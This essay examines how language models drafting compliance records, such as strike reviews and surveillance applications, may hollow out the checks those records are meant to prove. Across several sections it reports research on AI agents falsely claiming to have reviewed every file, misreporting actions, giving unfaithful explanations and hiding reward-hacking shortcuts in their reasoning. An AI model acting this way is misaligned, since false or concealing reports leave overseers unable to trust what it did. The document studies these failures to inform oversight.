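# AI-written compliance records and accountability in security agencies

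## Compliance records in security agencies and what they are meant to prove

Armies, intelligence services and police forces have to justify much of what they do to people. Before a strike, a wiretap or an arrest, law or internal rules require someone to check certain facts and legal conditions, and to document the check in a compliance record. Examples include a military lawyer's approval of an air strike, a sworn application to watch a suspect, and a police officer's account of the grounds for an arrest. Officials have recently begun using language models, AI systems that predict text from a prompt and their training data, to draft official documents. A complete and fluent record used to be fair evidence that somebody had done the work it describes, but it may not be when a model wrote it.

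In a 2011 Newsweek article, John Rizzo, formerly the CIA's acting general counsel (its chief lawyer), described the records the agency used to approve the killing of suspected terrorists, mostly by drone in Pakistan. The article is attached to *Notice of Additional Authority* (2011), a court filing by the American Civil Liberties Union. Roughly ten lawyers at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center wrote cables, often five pages long, arguing that a particular person posed a grave threat to the United States. Finished cables ended with a fixed sentence, "Therefore we request approval for targeting for lethal operation." Below it was a space for the general counsel's signature and the word "concurred." Rizzo saw about one of these finished cables a month.

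An inspector who pulls a signed cable from the archive ten years later can infer that a senior lawyer had the text in front of him and signed it. The text probably also persuaded him, since Rizzo described senior lawyers refusing to sign when the evidence was thin. They told their subordinates "You guys did not make a case" and sent the memo back. A case that rested on someone's supposed presence at a meeting was "too squishy."

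She can't infer that the man was a threat, or that Rizzo opened the supporting material. She also can't tell which legal test he had in mind. Chesney (2011) pointed out at the time, in *The CIA, Lawyers, and Targeting Decisions*, that the published account omitted which legal standard the lawyers applied and whether they used the law of armed conflict at all. The account also comes largely from one retired official with an interest in looking careful, though Michael Scheuer, who once ran the CIA's bin Laden unit and thought the hurdles were sometimes too high, also called the lawyers "very picky".

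In 2011, five pages of argument about a particular man also meant that a lawyer had spent time with his file, though this was so obvious that nobody would have bothered to state it.

### The record and the check

Procedural accountability means holding officials to account by requiring set steps, and records of those steps, that others can inspect. The records are meant to show that officials did the underlying checks, such as reading the source, looking at recent imagery and weighing the law. Relying on records is second best, but an overseer can't watch the checks and can't easily tell afterwards whether the decision was right. It works as long as a record of a check reliably indicates that the check was done. Hollowing is the loss of the underlying checks while the records of them continue or improve.

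How much a compliance record proves depends on how often it would exist even if nobody had done the check. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officers do the check in 80 cases out of 100 and write a complete record each time. They skip it in the other 20, but because a convincing record is laborious to fake, only 2 of those cases end up with one. An inspector who reads a complete record can then be about 98 per cent sure (80 out of 82) that someone did the check. If all 100 cases had complete records, she could be only 80 per cent sure, the same as before she opened the file. The files would look better, but reading them would no longer help her tell whether the check was done. This assumes that officers still check as often as before. If they notice that they can have a complete record without doing the check, they will also start to check less often, a decline known as hollowing.

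People can produce false records without a computer. A writer in Small Wars Journal cites a 2015 study which found that many US Army leaders skipped the quarterly counselling they owed their subordinates and made up dates for it. The same writer once received an award, two years late, whose text was plainly about another officer, with the writer's name substituted.

### What a record is for

Much of a compliance record's value comes from the process of writing it. A lawyer who has to explain in writing why a man is a grave threat may discover that the file holds little more than a rumour about a meeting. Lawyers examine the evidence because it is hard to write the explanation without doing so.

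A superior then has to decide. Rizzo could not redo the work of ten lawyers, but he could read five pages and ask whether the argument held. Scheuer remembered a two-page dossier with an appendix of supporting information, "if anybody wanted to read all of it." This division of labour is sensible, provided the two pages fairly summarise the supporting information.

The remaining job of a compliance record is to let someone who had no part in the decision test it, sometimes years later. That person may be a judge, a member of a legislative committee or an inspector general, the internal watchdog who audits a US agency and reports to its head and to Congress. Besides the conclusion, the reviewer needs to know what information the officials had, on what date, and who vouched for it. Even establishing that records exist can be hard. When the ACLU asked for records on drone killings, the CIA refused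 to confirm or deny that it had any, and the ACLU's lawyers resorted to a magazine interview to argue that the records existed.

A record can do one of these jobs without doing the others. A clear summary by someone who never opened the file may serve a busy general counsel well without making the writer work through the evidence or giving a later judge any sources to follow.

All bureaucracies keep records, but security agencies depend on theirs more heavily because they lack most other ways of catching a mistake. When a town grants a bad building permit, the neighbours will complain. A security agency's decisions are secret, so the public, the press and most of the government never learn that they were made.

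Secrecy usually means that nobody is there to challenge the official account. In a criminal trial, the defence lawyer has every reason to look for holes in the police account, but nobody speaks for the target of a strike. The secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on US government requests to watch a person (FISA applications), ordinarily hears only from the government. The FBI must keep a Woods file with a supporting document for every factual statement in such an application, which partly substitutes for an opposing lawyer's scrutiny. Police work lies somewhere in between, since an arrest report may eventually reach a defence lawyer.

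Some of the harm security agencies do is also permanent. A court can refund a fine, but it can't undo a death or make an agency unlearn what it overheard. Karim Khan sued over a 2009 strike in Waziristan, but he could do so only after it had killed his son and brother. More serious actions don't always get more checking, either. Critics noted in 2011 that American officials went through more checks to wiretap someone at home than to target someone abroad.

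Results are a poor guide to whether a killing was justified, even when officials look at them. Rizzo made a point of watching some of the killings on live video. In one that he described, the man climbed out of his vehicle before the explosion killed him, and his family survived. The footage could show that the strike was clean, but officials would need the cable to judge whether the man belonged on the list.

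### When form and practice separate

Organisation theorists noticed long ago that written procedures can differ from the work people do without anyone planning a deception. When Meyer and Rowan wrote *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the prevailing theories held that organisations had formal structure (offices, programmes and written rules) because it coordinated work efficiently, yet researchers kept finding only a loose link between the rules and the work. Meyer and Rowan argued that many organisations adopt rules because society regards them as proper. A school or hospital with the expected departments and procedures gains legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the procedures help the work.

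General rules often fit particular cases badly, and an organisation that insisted on a close match would only expose its own inconsistencies. Organisations therefore let their formal rules and daily work separate, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals and don't look too closely, and goals become vague. Inspection becomes a formality, since a real inspection implies that somebody may not be doing the job. Day to day, people assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

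Some of this fits security agencies well. Meyer and Rowan place organisations on a continuum, from producers whose output a customer can inspect to bodies whose output is hard to appraise, and they count government bureaucracies among the latter. Even insiders find it hard to judge whether a year of surveillance was necessary. But the paper offers propositions, argued mostly from schools, hospitals and firms, and does not test them on an intelligence service. It is also milder than its subtitle, *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony*, suggests. Meyer and Rowan write that the good faith is "in no way fraudulent," and that staff who keep up the ceremony also commit themselves to making things work backstage. A decoupled agency may therefore still check its facts informally, without recording the checks on the form. Hollowing is the narrower case in which this backstage work has stopped too.

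Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) asked why auditing had grown so rapidly in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, spreading from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment, and traced the growth to political demands for accountability. Auditors can seldom redo a surgeon's work, so they examine the system of controls instead, checking whether a procedure exists and whether documents show that staff followed it. Organisations respond by making themselves auditable, and an auditor can then honestly pass a hospital after very little contact with the surgery itself.

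The argument may be too broad, since a forensic audit of a bank and a quality review of a university department have little in common beyond the name. Power's word "ritual" also understates the stakes for the people under review. Bruen (2010) observed in *The System Cannot Fail* that success or failure in an audit can matter critically to their future. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) answered another complaint, about the mechanism by which the effects persist and change, with a later model of the audit trail as a "formative process." This version of the theory is more useful for compliance records because it draws attention to how producing the trail affects the people who produce it.

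In *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap*, Schlanger (2014) describes a system at the NSA, the US agency that intercepts communications, that she calls intelligence legalism. It combines substantive rules with the status of law, limited enforcement by courts, and lawyers with real power. In *The Problem With Legalism in the Surveillance State*, published in Just Security, she adds that hundreds of people in the intelligence agencies spend all or most of their workdays on compliance and oversight. She objects that they ask "Can we (legally) do X?" and hardly ever "Should we do X?" Even perfect compliance would leave a gap, because almost nobody has the job of weighing a lawful programme against its harm to privacy.

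*Infiltrate the NSA*, in Democracy Journal, favors keeping the lawyers and treats legalism as a useful corrective to the agency's earlier practices. Before the reforms of the late 1970s, the article recounts, the NSA spent decades collecting most of the telegrams that people in the United States sent abroad and reading them.

Schlanger's argument assumes that the compliance is largely real. A reviewer in Jotwell concluded from it that the NSA is not a rogue enterprise and is committed to a complex legal regime. Jennifer Granick doubted this in a reply to Schlanger in Just Security. In her view, the NSA had not followed the rules since 9/11 and had used legalistic justifications to pursue other goals. If Schlanger is right, a file can truthfully document a lawful act that perhaps nobody should have ordered. The legal reasoning in the file may instead be a cover for other goals, if Granick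 is right. Hollowing can happen even when the rule is sound and the person signing is sincere, if nobody has looked at the source.

### Language models and the public evidence

A language model generates text in small pieces, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for each piece that could come next based on the text so far, picks one, adds it, and repeats. Developers set the model's internal numbers by training it on enormous quantities of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. An article in The JAG Reporter, a journal for US Air Force lawyers, explains that such models encode relationships among their training data and use them to calculate the most probable response to a prompt. If the prompt asks for a strike review in the usual format, "Analysts reviewed recent imagery of the site" is a very probable sentence, and the model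 can produce it whether or not any analyst did. A model with access to the agency's files can also do some real checking, for instance by opening the imagery log and comparing dates, but the finished sentence may read the same whether or not it checked.

Agencies' use of AI to write compliance records is only partly public, but some related uses are well documented. American police departments openly use software that drafts reports from body-camera recordings. The Pentagon drafts some of its reports to Congress with AI, which its technology chief estimates cuts the work from about 200 hours to about five, according to AI Directory's *Pentagon using AI to draft Congress reports*. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a use closer to a legal check. Maven, the Pentagon's intelligence and targeting platform, has a feature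 that processes requests to share intelligence with allies and includes a policy library powered by a language model.

The evidence on strikes is weaker. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) said in March that the Pentagon was "reportedly" using AI in the war with Iran to generate and rank targets and "even evaluate whether the targeting is legal." That sentence may well be based on press accounts from earlier that month, which mentioned "automated reasoning" about the legal grounds for a strike. If so, the two are not independent evidence. The Brennan Center's wording is also vague. It could mean a language model that writes a legal analysis, or much simpler software that compares a target's coordinates with a list of hospitals and schools.

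The case closest to Rizzo's cable would be a strike review that a model drafted and a judge advocate (a military lawyer who advises commanders) then signed. This remains a fear. As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed public instance of such a review, and CSIS describes none in its somewhat detailed account of Maven's language-model tools. There is also no confirmed instance of a model-written FISA application.

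That offers little reassurance, because the files are secret and Maven's users can already run "ad hoc analyses" on documents they upload, according to product documentation that CSIS reviewed. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Defense One, 2026) reported that every US combatant command uses the platform. A lawyer who uploaded a target folder and asked for a draft would leave no publicly visible trace. Congress may not know much more. In November 2026, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what members should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

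## What changes when a model drafts the justification

Suppose a judge advocate has to review a proposed strike on a warehouse that analysts believe holds rockets. He must record on the form who uses the building, how recent the imagery is, how many civilians live nearby, what damage the weapon would do and why the attack would be lawful. The newest image is five weeks old, so he calls the analyst for a later one. Under civilians he writes "none observed," then wonders whether anybody looked at an hour when people would have been there. By the last box he may have persuaded himself that the attack would be lawful. If he hasn't, he sends the form back with a question.

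Suppose the person reviewing a proposed strike has a language model, and a commander plainly wants the strike. The reviewer uploads the folder and the blank form and asks for a review concluding that the attack is lawful. Within a minute, the model fills every box with a competent paragraph. The reviewer reads the draft, changes a few words and signs it.

Four things can go wrong when a model drafts the justification. The model may produce reasons to fit a decision the commander has already made. It may fill a gap in the folder with a plausible but unsupported claim. If a model also recommended the target, the reasons it gives may not be the ones that led to the recommendation. Even if every line of the draft is accurate, people may miss doubts that writing it themselves would have raised. The evidence on these problems is uneven, and nearly all of it comes from outside security agencies.

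### Reasons written to fit a decision

Officials rationalised their decisions long before they had software. The CIA's lawyers wrote their cables to persuade, but a lawyer with little evidence runs out of things to write, and a general counsel can see that. A model produces as many paragraphs for a weak case as for a strong one, so the length and polish of the argument no longer show how much evidence the writer had.

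In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) measured how readily models adjust their reasoning to reach an answer that somebody else supplies. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint favouring one option, and counted how often the model switched to that option. One hint was an expert's opinion, and another was a formatting tag that marked an option as correct. The most effective hint placed an answer in the conversation as though the model had already given it, then asked the model to explain it. A lawyer does much the same when typing in a conclusion and asking a model to justify it.

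The results also varied by subject, with the models holding out most often on algebra problems and giving way more on common-sense questions. Judging whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive is much closer to common sense than to algebra.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained a classifier on the models' internal activity just before any reasoning appeared. It predicted a switch about as well as a separate language model that read the whole written explanation afterwards, so in many of these cases the answer was more or less settled before the explanation began. The largest of the three models had only about eight billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), and the leading systems may resist hints better. But that would help little here, because the lawyer has given an instruction rather than a hint, and a model that follows instructions well will probably carry it out.

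### Plausible facts in the gaps

If the folder has no date for the imagery, a person leaves that part of the form blank or finds out the date. A model may well write a sentence about recent imagery instead, because finished forms seldom contain blanks. Prosecutors' filings in American courts have already included invented citations. A judge can look up a citation, but an invented statement that somebody did a check is harder to catch because there may be nothing to look up.

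Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of statement in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They used agents, which are models that work through a task by opening files and running commands. Each agent had to review a set of files, for example to audit a billing service for security holes or vet a collection of mathematical proofs, and then report how it had scoped the review. The files were short enough for every model to take in at once, and nobody told the agents to cut corners. They compared each report with the log of what the agent had opened, leniently counting a file as read if a single line unique to it appeared in the log.

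In 1,140 runs across 12 models, agents reviewing files left at least one unread 67.9 per cent of the time. In those runs, the final report explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8 per cent of cases, omitted the gap in 27.5 per cent, and disclosed it in about a fifth. Agents that falsely claimed a full review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

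An inspector would want to know how far to trust a report that claims a full review. Agents read every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in another 409. Even if the agents reported all 366 complete reviews as complete, a reader who believed such claims would be right only 47 per cent of the time. Models varied a lot, and the next release of any of them might behave differently. When they had not read every file, Claude Opus 5 disclosed this in 25 of 61 runs and GPT-5.6-sol in 3 of 59.

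Models also misreport single actions. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that claimed to have redacted information or uploaded a file when the log contained no such step. In one run, the agent's summary falsely stated that it had dealt with a customer "without revealing internal risk flags". Compliance records consist largely of language about policy, which the paper warns can make an unsafe run look "superficially compliant".

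### Stated reasons and real ones

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer. Faithfulness matters most when software picks out a person or a building and a model then explains the choice, because that explanation goes into the file.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven models act as recruiters, loan officers and admissions officers. They changed one attribute of an application at a time and looked for attributes that shifted decisions without appearing among the stated reasons. One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one applicant, citing too much debt relative to income, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same debt. Neither explanation cited religion. Over 2,500 applications the effect was small,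 at 3.7 percentage points in favour of minority religions. But each explanation was sensible when read alone, and an inspector normally reads one file at a time.

Two studies by Richard Young used blunter influences. *Lie to Me* (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. When a hint changed the answer, the model acknowledged the hint in its step-by-step reasoning between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Earlier tests by other researchers found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

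An agency would normally file a model's answer but not the reasoning before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4 per cent of cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not. The reverse happened in 0.5 per cent. The omission rate rose to 72.2 per cent when the hint was an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, which is a concern for anyone who uses a model to justify a conclusion already reached.

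These percentages are rougher than they look. Young searched for keywords such as "professor" or "leaked", which would miss paraphrases. Short answers to multiple-choice questions also leave out most things, so omitting a hint isn't necessarily concealment. These problems cast more doubt on the size of the gap than on its direction.

Training can unintentionally widen the gap between what a model does and what its written reasoning discloses. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of earning a good score without properly doing the task, was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning at Google. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report, which concern a small training run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61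 per cent rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent at the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause.

Other kinds of training pressure can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models took shortcuts while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the task. This happened when training included a common penalty for drifting far from the model's original outputs.

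Something like this could happen at an agency without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose the agency tunes a drafting tool on the drafts that reviewers accepted, and reviewers tend to send back drafts that mention old imagery. The tool may then stop mentioning the age of the imagery, even if nobody obtains a newer picture. This scenario extrapolates a long way from a small experiment.

### Doubts that never come up

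The judge advocate typed "none observed", which made him wonder what time of day the analysts had watched the warehouse. A model could have written the same true statement from the same folder. He might still have asked the question if he had read those words in a finished draft, but that seems less likely because nothing in the draft would have been wrong.

There is little direct evidence that people skip some of their reasoning when a model drafts the justification, and the effect is hard to measure. The closest evidence comes from hospitals, where electronic records have long filled in standard findings automatically. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) had observers shadow nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 visits. The researchers told the doctors that they were studying how long things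 took. The typical record showed that the doctor had covered 14 body systems when asking about symptoms, but the audio recordings typically supported only five. The observers could confirm 38.5 per cent of the recorded symptom reviews and 53.2 per cent of the recorded physical examinations. More than half of the records used a stock statement that all other systems were negative.

But the doctors' false entries were concentrated in the examinations that mattered least. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, only 3 of 55 records contained an unsupported examination of that part of the body. For the ears, nose and throat of the same group, the figure was 27 of 33. The doctors seem to have kept doing the checks that might change a diagnosis and let the form fill in the rest. Judge advocates might do the same. That would be somewhat reassuring, but only if they can tell in advance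 which checks matter.

Medical records written with a scribe's help were about as accurate as those written without one, though Berdahl and colleagues had too few cases to settle the point. This suggests that handing over the typing isn't enough to stop people thinking. But a doctor with a scribe still sees the patient, while a lawyer has only the case file and may not open it if a model drafts the justification.

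### How much a good record still proves

Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence. Applied to an inspector holding a good record, it reads:

P(check | good record) = P(good record | check) × P(check) ÷ P(good record)

These numbers are again illustrative. Officers still do the check in 80 per cent of cases, but only 95 per cent of those checks lead to a good record. Before models arrived, 20 per cent of skipped checks also led to a good record, because some people are good at faking. Out of 1,000 cases, 760 have a good record with a check behind it, and 40 have one without a check. An inspector who sees a good record can be 95 per cent sure (760 out of 800) that someone did the check.

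If a model raises the 20 per cent to 93, the number of good records without a check rises from 40 to 186. The inspector's confidence then falls back to about the 80 per cent she started with (760 out of 946).

Sloppy records also become less useful for finding skipped checks. In the first case, 160 of the 200 sloppy records come from skipped checks, so an inspector can use them to decide where to investigate. With the model, only 54 of the thousand records are sloppy, and 40 of those belong to officers who did the work but wrote it up badly. An inspector who kept pursuing sloppy records would mostly be investigating officers who had done their checks.

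Something similar has happened to job applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications made between January 2021 and July 2024 for about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where freelancers bid for tasks that employers post. They used a language model to score how well each letter was tailored to the job, and click times to estimate how long the applicant had spent reading the advertisement and writing. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between letters) helped an applicant as much as lowering their bid by about $26. Applicants who spent longer wrote better letters and, once hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

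By 2024 the same advantage was worth about $15. In April 2023 the website had introduced a tool that wrote the letter at the press of a button. The tool's letters averaged 155 words, compared with 89 in the earlier period, and scored more than twice as high. Among these letters, more time spent was associated with a lower score. Letters had largely stopped reflecting effort. Across the whole market, a good letter no longer predicted a five-star job, although time spent still did.

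The letters' scores varied more than before, so an inspector shouldn't expect to recognise hollow records by their similarity.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which letters carried no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of applicants 19 per cent less often and the weakest fifth 14 per cent more often. This is an extreme case, and other researchers have found milder effects. Columbia Business School reports experiments by Bo Cowgill and colleagues in which AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less skilled ones by 4 to 9 per cent. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that models helped weaker applicants most, but chiefly in standardised parts of the letter that recruiters cared less about. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using models placed more value on good letters written without them.

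A letter that took a minute and a half is a poor comparison for a sworn application that took weeks and in which a false statement can end a career. But employers could spot a bad hire within days, so they soon discovered that letters had become less informative and discounted them. An inspector rarely learns which strikes rested on a skipped check, so she may go on treating good files as 95 per cent reliable long after that has stopped being true.

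### Whether the officer still checks

The Bayes calculation kept the share of real checks at 80 per cent. A second piece of arithmetic suggests that it wouldn't stay there. Let *k* be the hours a check takes, *w* the hours to write up a real check, and *f* the hours to produce a convincing record without one. Let *q* be the chance that someone detects the fake, and *L* the penalty, expressed in hours. Doing the job costs *k* + *w*. Faking it costs *f* + *qL* on average. An officer who cares only about time will therefore do the check when

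*k* ≤ (*f* − *w*) + *qL*

Suppose a check takes an officer six hours and writing it up takes two. Faking the record takes five hours and carries a 5 per cent chance of a penalty worth 60 hours, which adds three hours on average. Both courses come to eight hours, so the officer has no reason to prefer either. If a model cuts both kinds of writing to 15 minutes, the honest course takes six and a quarter hours and faking comes to three and a quarter. The officer then skips any check that takes longer than three hours. To raise that threshold back to six hours, the agency has to double the chance of detection to 10 per cent or double the penalty.

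All the damage comes from the fall in *f*, the time it takes to fake a write-up. If the model sped up only the honest write-up and faking still took five hours, the right-hand side would rise to 7.75 hours and checking would become more attractive than before.

Most officers are not this calculating, and many would do the check even if nobody could catch them skipping it. The inequality describes officers who are close to skipping it on a day when they are behind. Oversight seems to affect such people. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* reports that the odds of a fictitious entry in the medical record fell by 26 per cent after doctors got feedback from covert visits by actors posing as patients. Feedback is gentler than a penalty, so this is only a loose test of *q*. An agency would more likely raise *q* by auditing a sample of files.

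Together, the two calculations show how records can improve while checking declines. Suppose the marginal officers stop checking and the share of real checks drops from 80 per cent to 60, while a model still produces good records for 93 per cent of the skipped ones. The chance that a good record reflects a real check is then only about 61 per cent. But the share of files that look good rises from 80 per cent to 94, so an agency that measured compliance by its files would report an improvement.

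### When a model helps

The judge advocate could instead have asked the model to use the same folder and form to list the boxes that the folder can't support, cite the page behind each statement, and note that the newest image is five weeks old. The model could also have drafted the case against the strike. If it actually reads page 40, it will probably catch a date there that a lawyer may miss at the end of a long shift.

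There is some evidence that models can help in this way. Arcuschin and colleagues used language models to suggest which unstated factors might be swaying a decision and to build paired applications to test them. They found influences that earlier manual studies had not covered, such as the formality of an applicant's writing. Smyth and colleagues found that agents covered more of the files when they had to hand parts of the review to other agents, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

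In the incentive calculation, help of this kind lowers *k*. If a model that retrieves and compares documents cuts the check from six hours to three, the officer is back at the balance point with detection still at 5 per cent, even though faking takes 15 minutes. Citations raise *f*, because a fake record then needs a real document to point to. A second person can also open the cited source and see whether it supports the sentence, which takes much less time than repeating the whole check. The citation alone doesn't prove that it does, or that the lawyer read the source.

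The argument that faster drafting leaves more time for checking is weaker, because somebody has to decide to spend the saved time that way. On Freelancer.com, the average time per application, including reading the advertisement, fell from 1.47 minutes to 1.08. Over the same period, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. Newcomers account for part of the rise, but there is little sign that applicants used the time they saved to read more carefully. A targeting cell should expect the same if its commander responds to faster drafting by lengthening the target list.

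A model is most likely to improve the check when the lawyer consults it before anyone has settled on an answer and the form accepts "not known" as an entry. It is more likely to reduce the check to a formality when the request already states the conclusion and the software won't submit a form with an empty box. Much also depends on the person who signs. A list of gaps is useful only if he follows it up, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence, makes that less likely.

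## Why the person who signs may not catch the gap

The usual safeguard for AI drafting, having a person read the draft before signing it, depends on that person being very good at catching false records. In the illustrative thousand cases, a model produced good records for 186 of the 200 skipped checks, while people faking records had produced 40. For a good record to be as trustworthy as it used to be, reviewers would have to stop 146 of those 186, or nearly four in five, without rejecting honest ones.

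Researchers who study automation distinguish two kinds of mistake. An error of omission happens when a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The judge advocate makes this error if the draft strike review doesn't mention the age of the imagery and he doesn't think to ask. An error of commission happens when a person follows the machine despite contrary evidence. He makes this error if the draft describes the imagery as recent, the log in the same folder shows that it is five weeks old, and he signs anyway.

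Hollowing depends heavily on omissions. A skipped check often leaves nothing that contradicts the draft, so the reviewer has to notice, for example, that a phone call never took place. Most recent experiments test errors of commission, which are easier to stage because the researcher only has to plant a wrong answer and count how many people accept it.

### The flight simulator

The classic experiment is *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which used 80 student volunteers and what Aviation Today (2000) called a basic flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. They also watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half had an automated aid that announced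 these events. These students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid gave no prompt on six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of the six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the instruments. Students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Yet students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for students without it. An agency that looked only at average performance would have kept the aid, and that might have been the right decision.

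A follow-up with 144 students tested several remedies that agencies favour. Pairs made as many errors as people working alone. The second crew member had to solve arithmetic problems as well as watch the instruments, which seems similar to the position of a busy second signatory. Putting the word "Verify" next to each instruction made no difference, and neither did telling students beforehand that they must verify. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change errors of omission.

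These were students working for course credit, and no lives were at stake. Mosier, Skitka and Heers ran a related experiment with professional pilots, in which making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, double-checked more and made fewer errors, though they may simply have been more careful to begin with. A signature line imposes accountability from outside, much as the experimenters did.

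The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had not been there when they explained their decisions. An officer who signs a statement that he confirmed the date of the imagery may therefore be sincere but mistaken, and questioning him later won't necessarily reveal the gap.

### Cadets and wrong advice

Officers have training that students lack, and some evidence suggests that it helps. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little experience relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most experienced.

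Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. These rates are low partly because about half the rounds carried correct advice. When only rounds with wrong advice are counted, the estimates rise to 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

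The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. That figure is probably inflated, but if it were accurate, distrust would be a much bigger problem than overreliance.

The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and got AI advice in 44 per cent of them, or about 520 rounds, and the analysis covers 516. Kahn and colleagues describe keeping only the rounds where the AI contradicted the cadet, but the count seems to include rounds where the two already agreed and the cadet had nothing to change. If so, the 8.3 per cent is probably somewhat low.

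Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time, against 4.6), although the advice was right or wrong at random regardless of the description. Kahn and colleagues treat this as good calibration, which it would be outside the laboratory. Official approval of a drafting tool is similarly reassuring, but it is little evidence that a particular draft is right.

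I would expect the cadets' resistance to plain wrong answers to carry over to trained officers better than anything else in the experiment.

The experiment's conditions were favorable to participants, though. They had the evidence on the screen, had already committed to an answer, and received one-word advice. A judge advocate who opens a finished draft may have formed no view of his own, and he has to read the evidence in a folder. The experiment also gave participants no chance to make an error of omission.

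### Doctors, lawyers and model-written text

Medical research has come closer to testing how well people review a draft. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

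Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The average includes three cases with sound advice, so the loss on the cases with faulty advice may have been closer to 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped, but the course plainly wasn't enough to prevent the lower scores.

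Law students have let model errors through too. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025), they completed legal tasks with and without AI. Students using OpenAI's o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also handed in some invented material. Those using a tool that retrieved real legal sources handed in about as much invented material as those working without AI. The students were drafting with the model rather than approving somebody else's draft, but they had the last chance to catch errors before handing in the work.

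*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for pathologists who reviewed tissue samples with the help of an image-reading AI. Strict adoption of the AI's errors did harm in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2 per cent. The AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the more useful figure is one in ten, which is still low. But a pathologist can check the AI's answer against the slide, while a lawyer reading a summary of the intelligence has nothing comparable to check it against unless he opens the source.

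Reviewers can also fail to benefit from good help. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning, even though the model did well by itself. An agency that only taught its officers to be suspicious of AI drafts might lose the benefit of the correct ones.

### What a written rationale does to the reader

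Written reasons should help a reviewer more than the bare word "lawful" does, because he can look for errors in each step. But if he finds no flaw in the logic, he may feel that he has reviewed the facts as well. He can check the logic from the page alone, whereas checking the facts requires opening the folder. The page also contains arguments for only one side, so he has to find the others himself.

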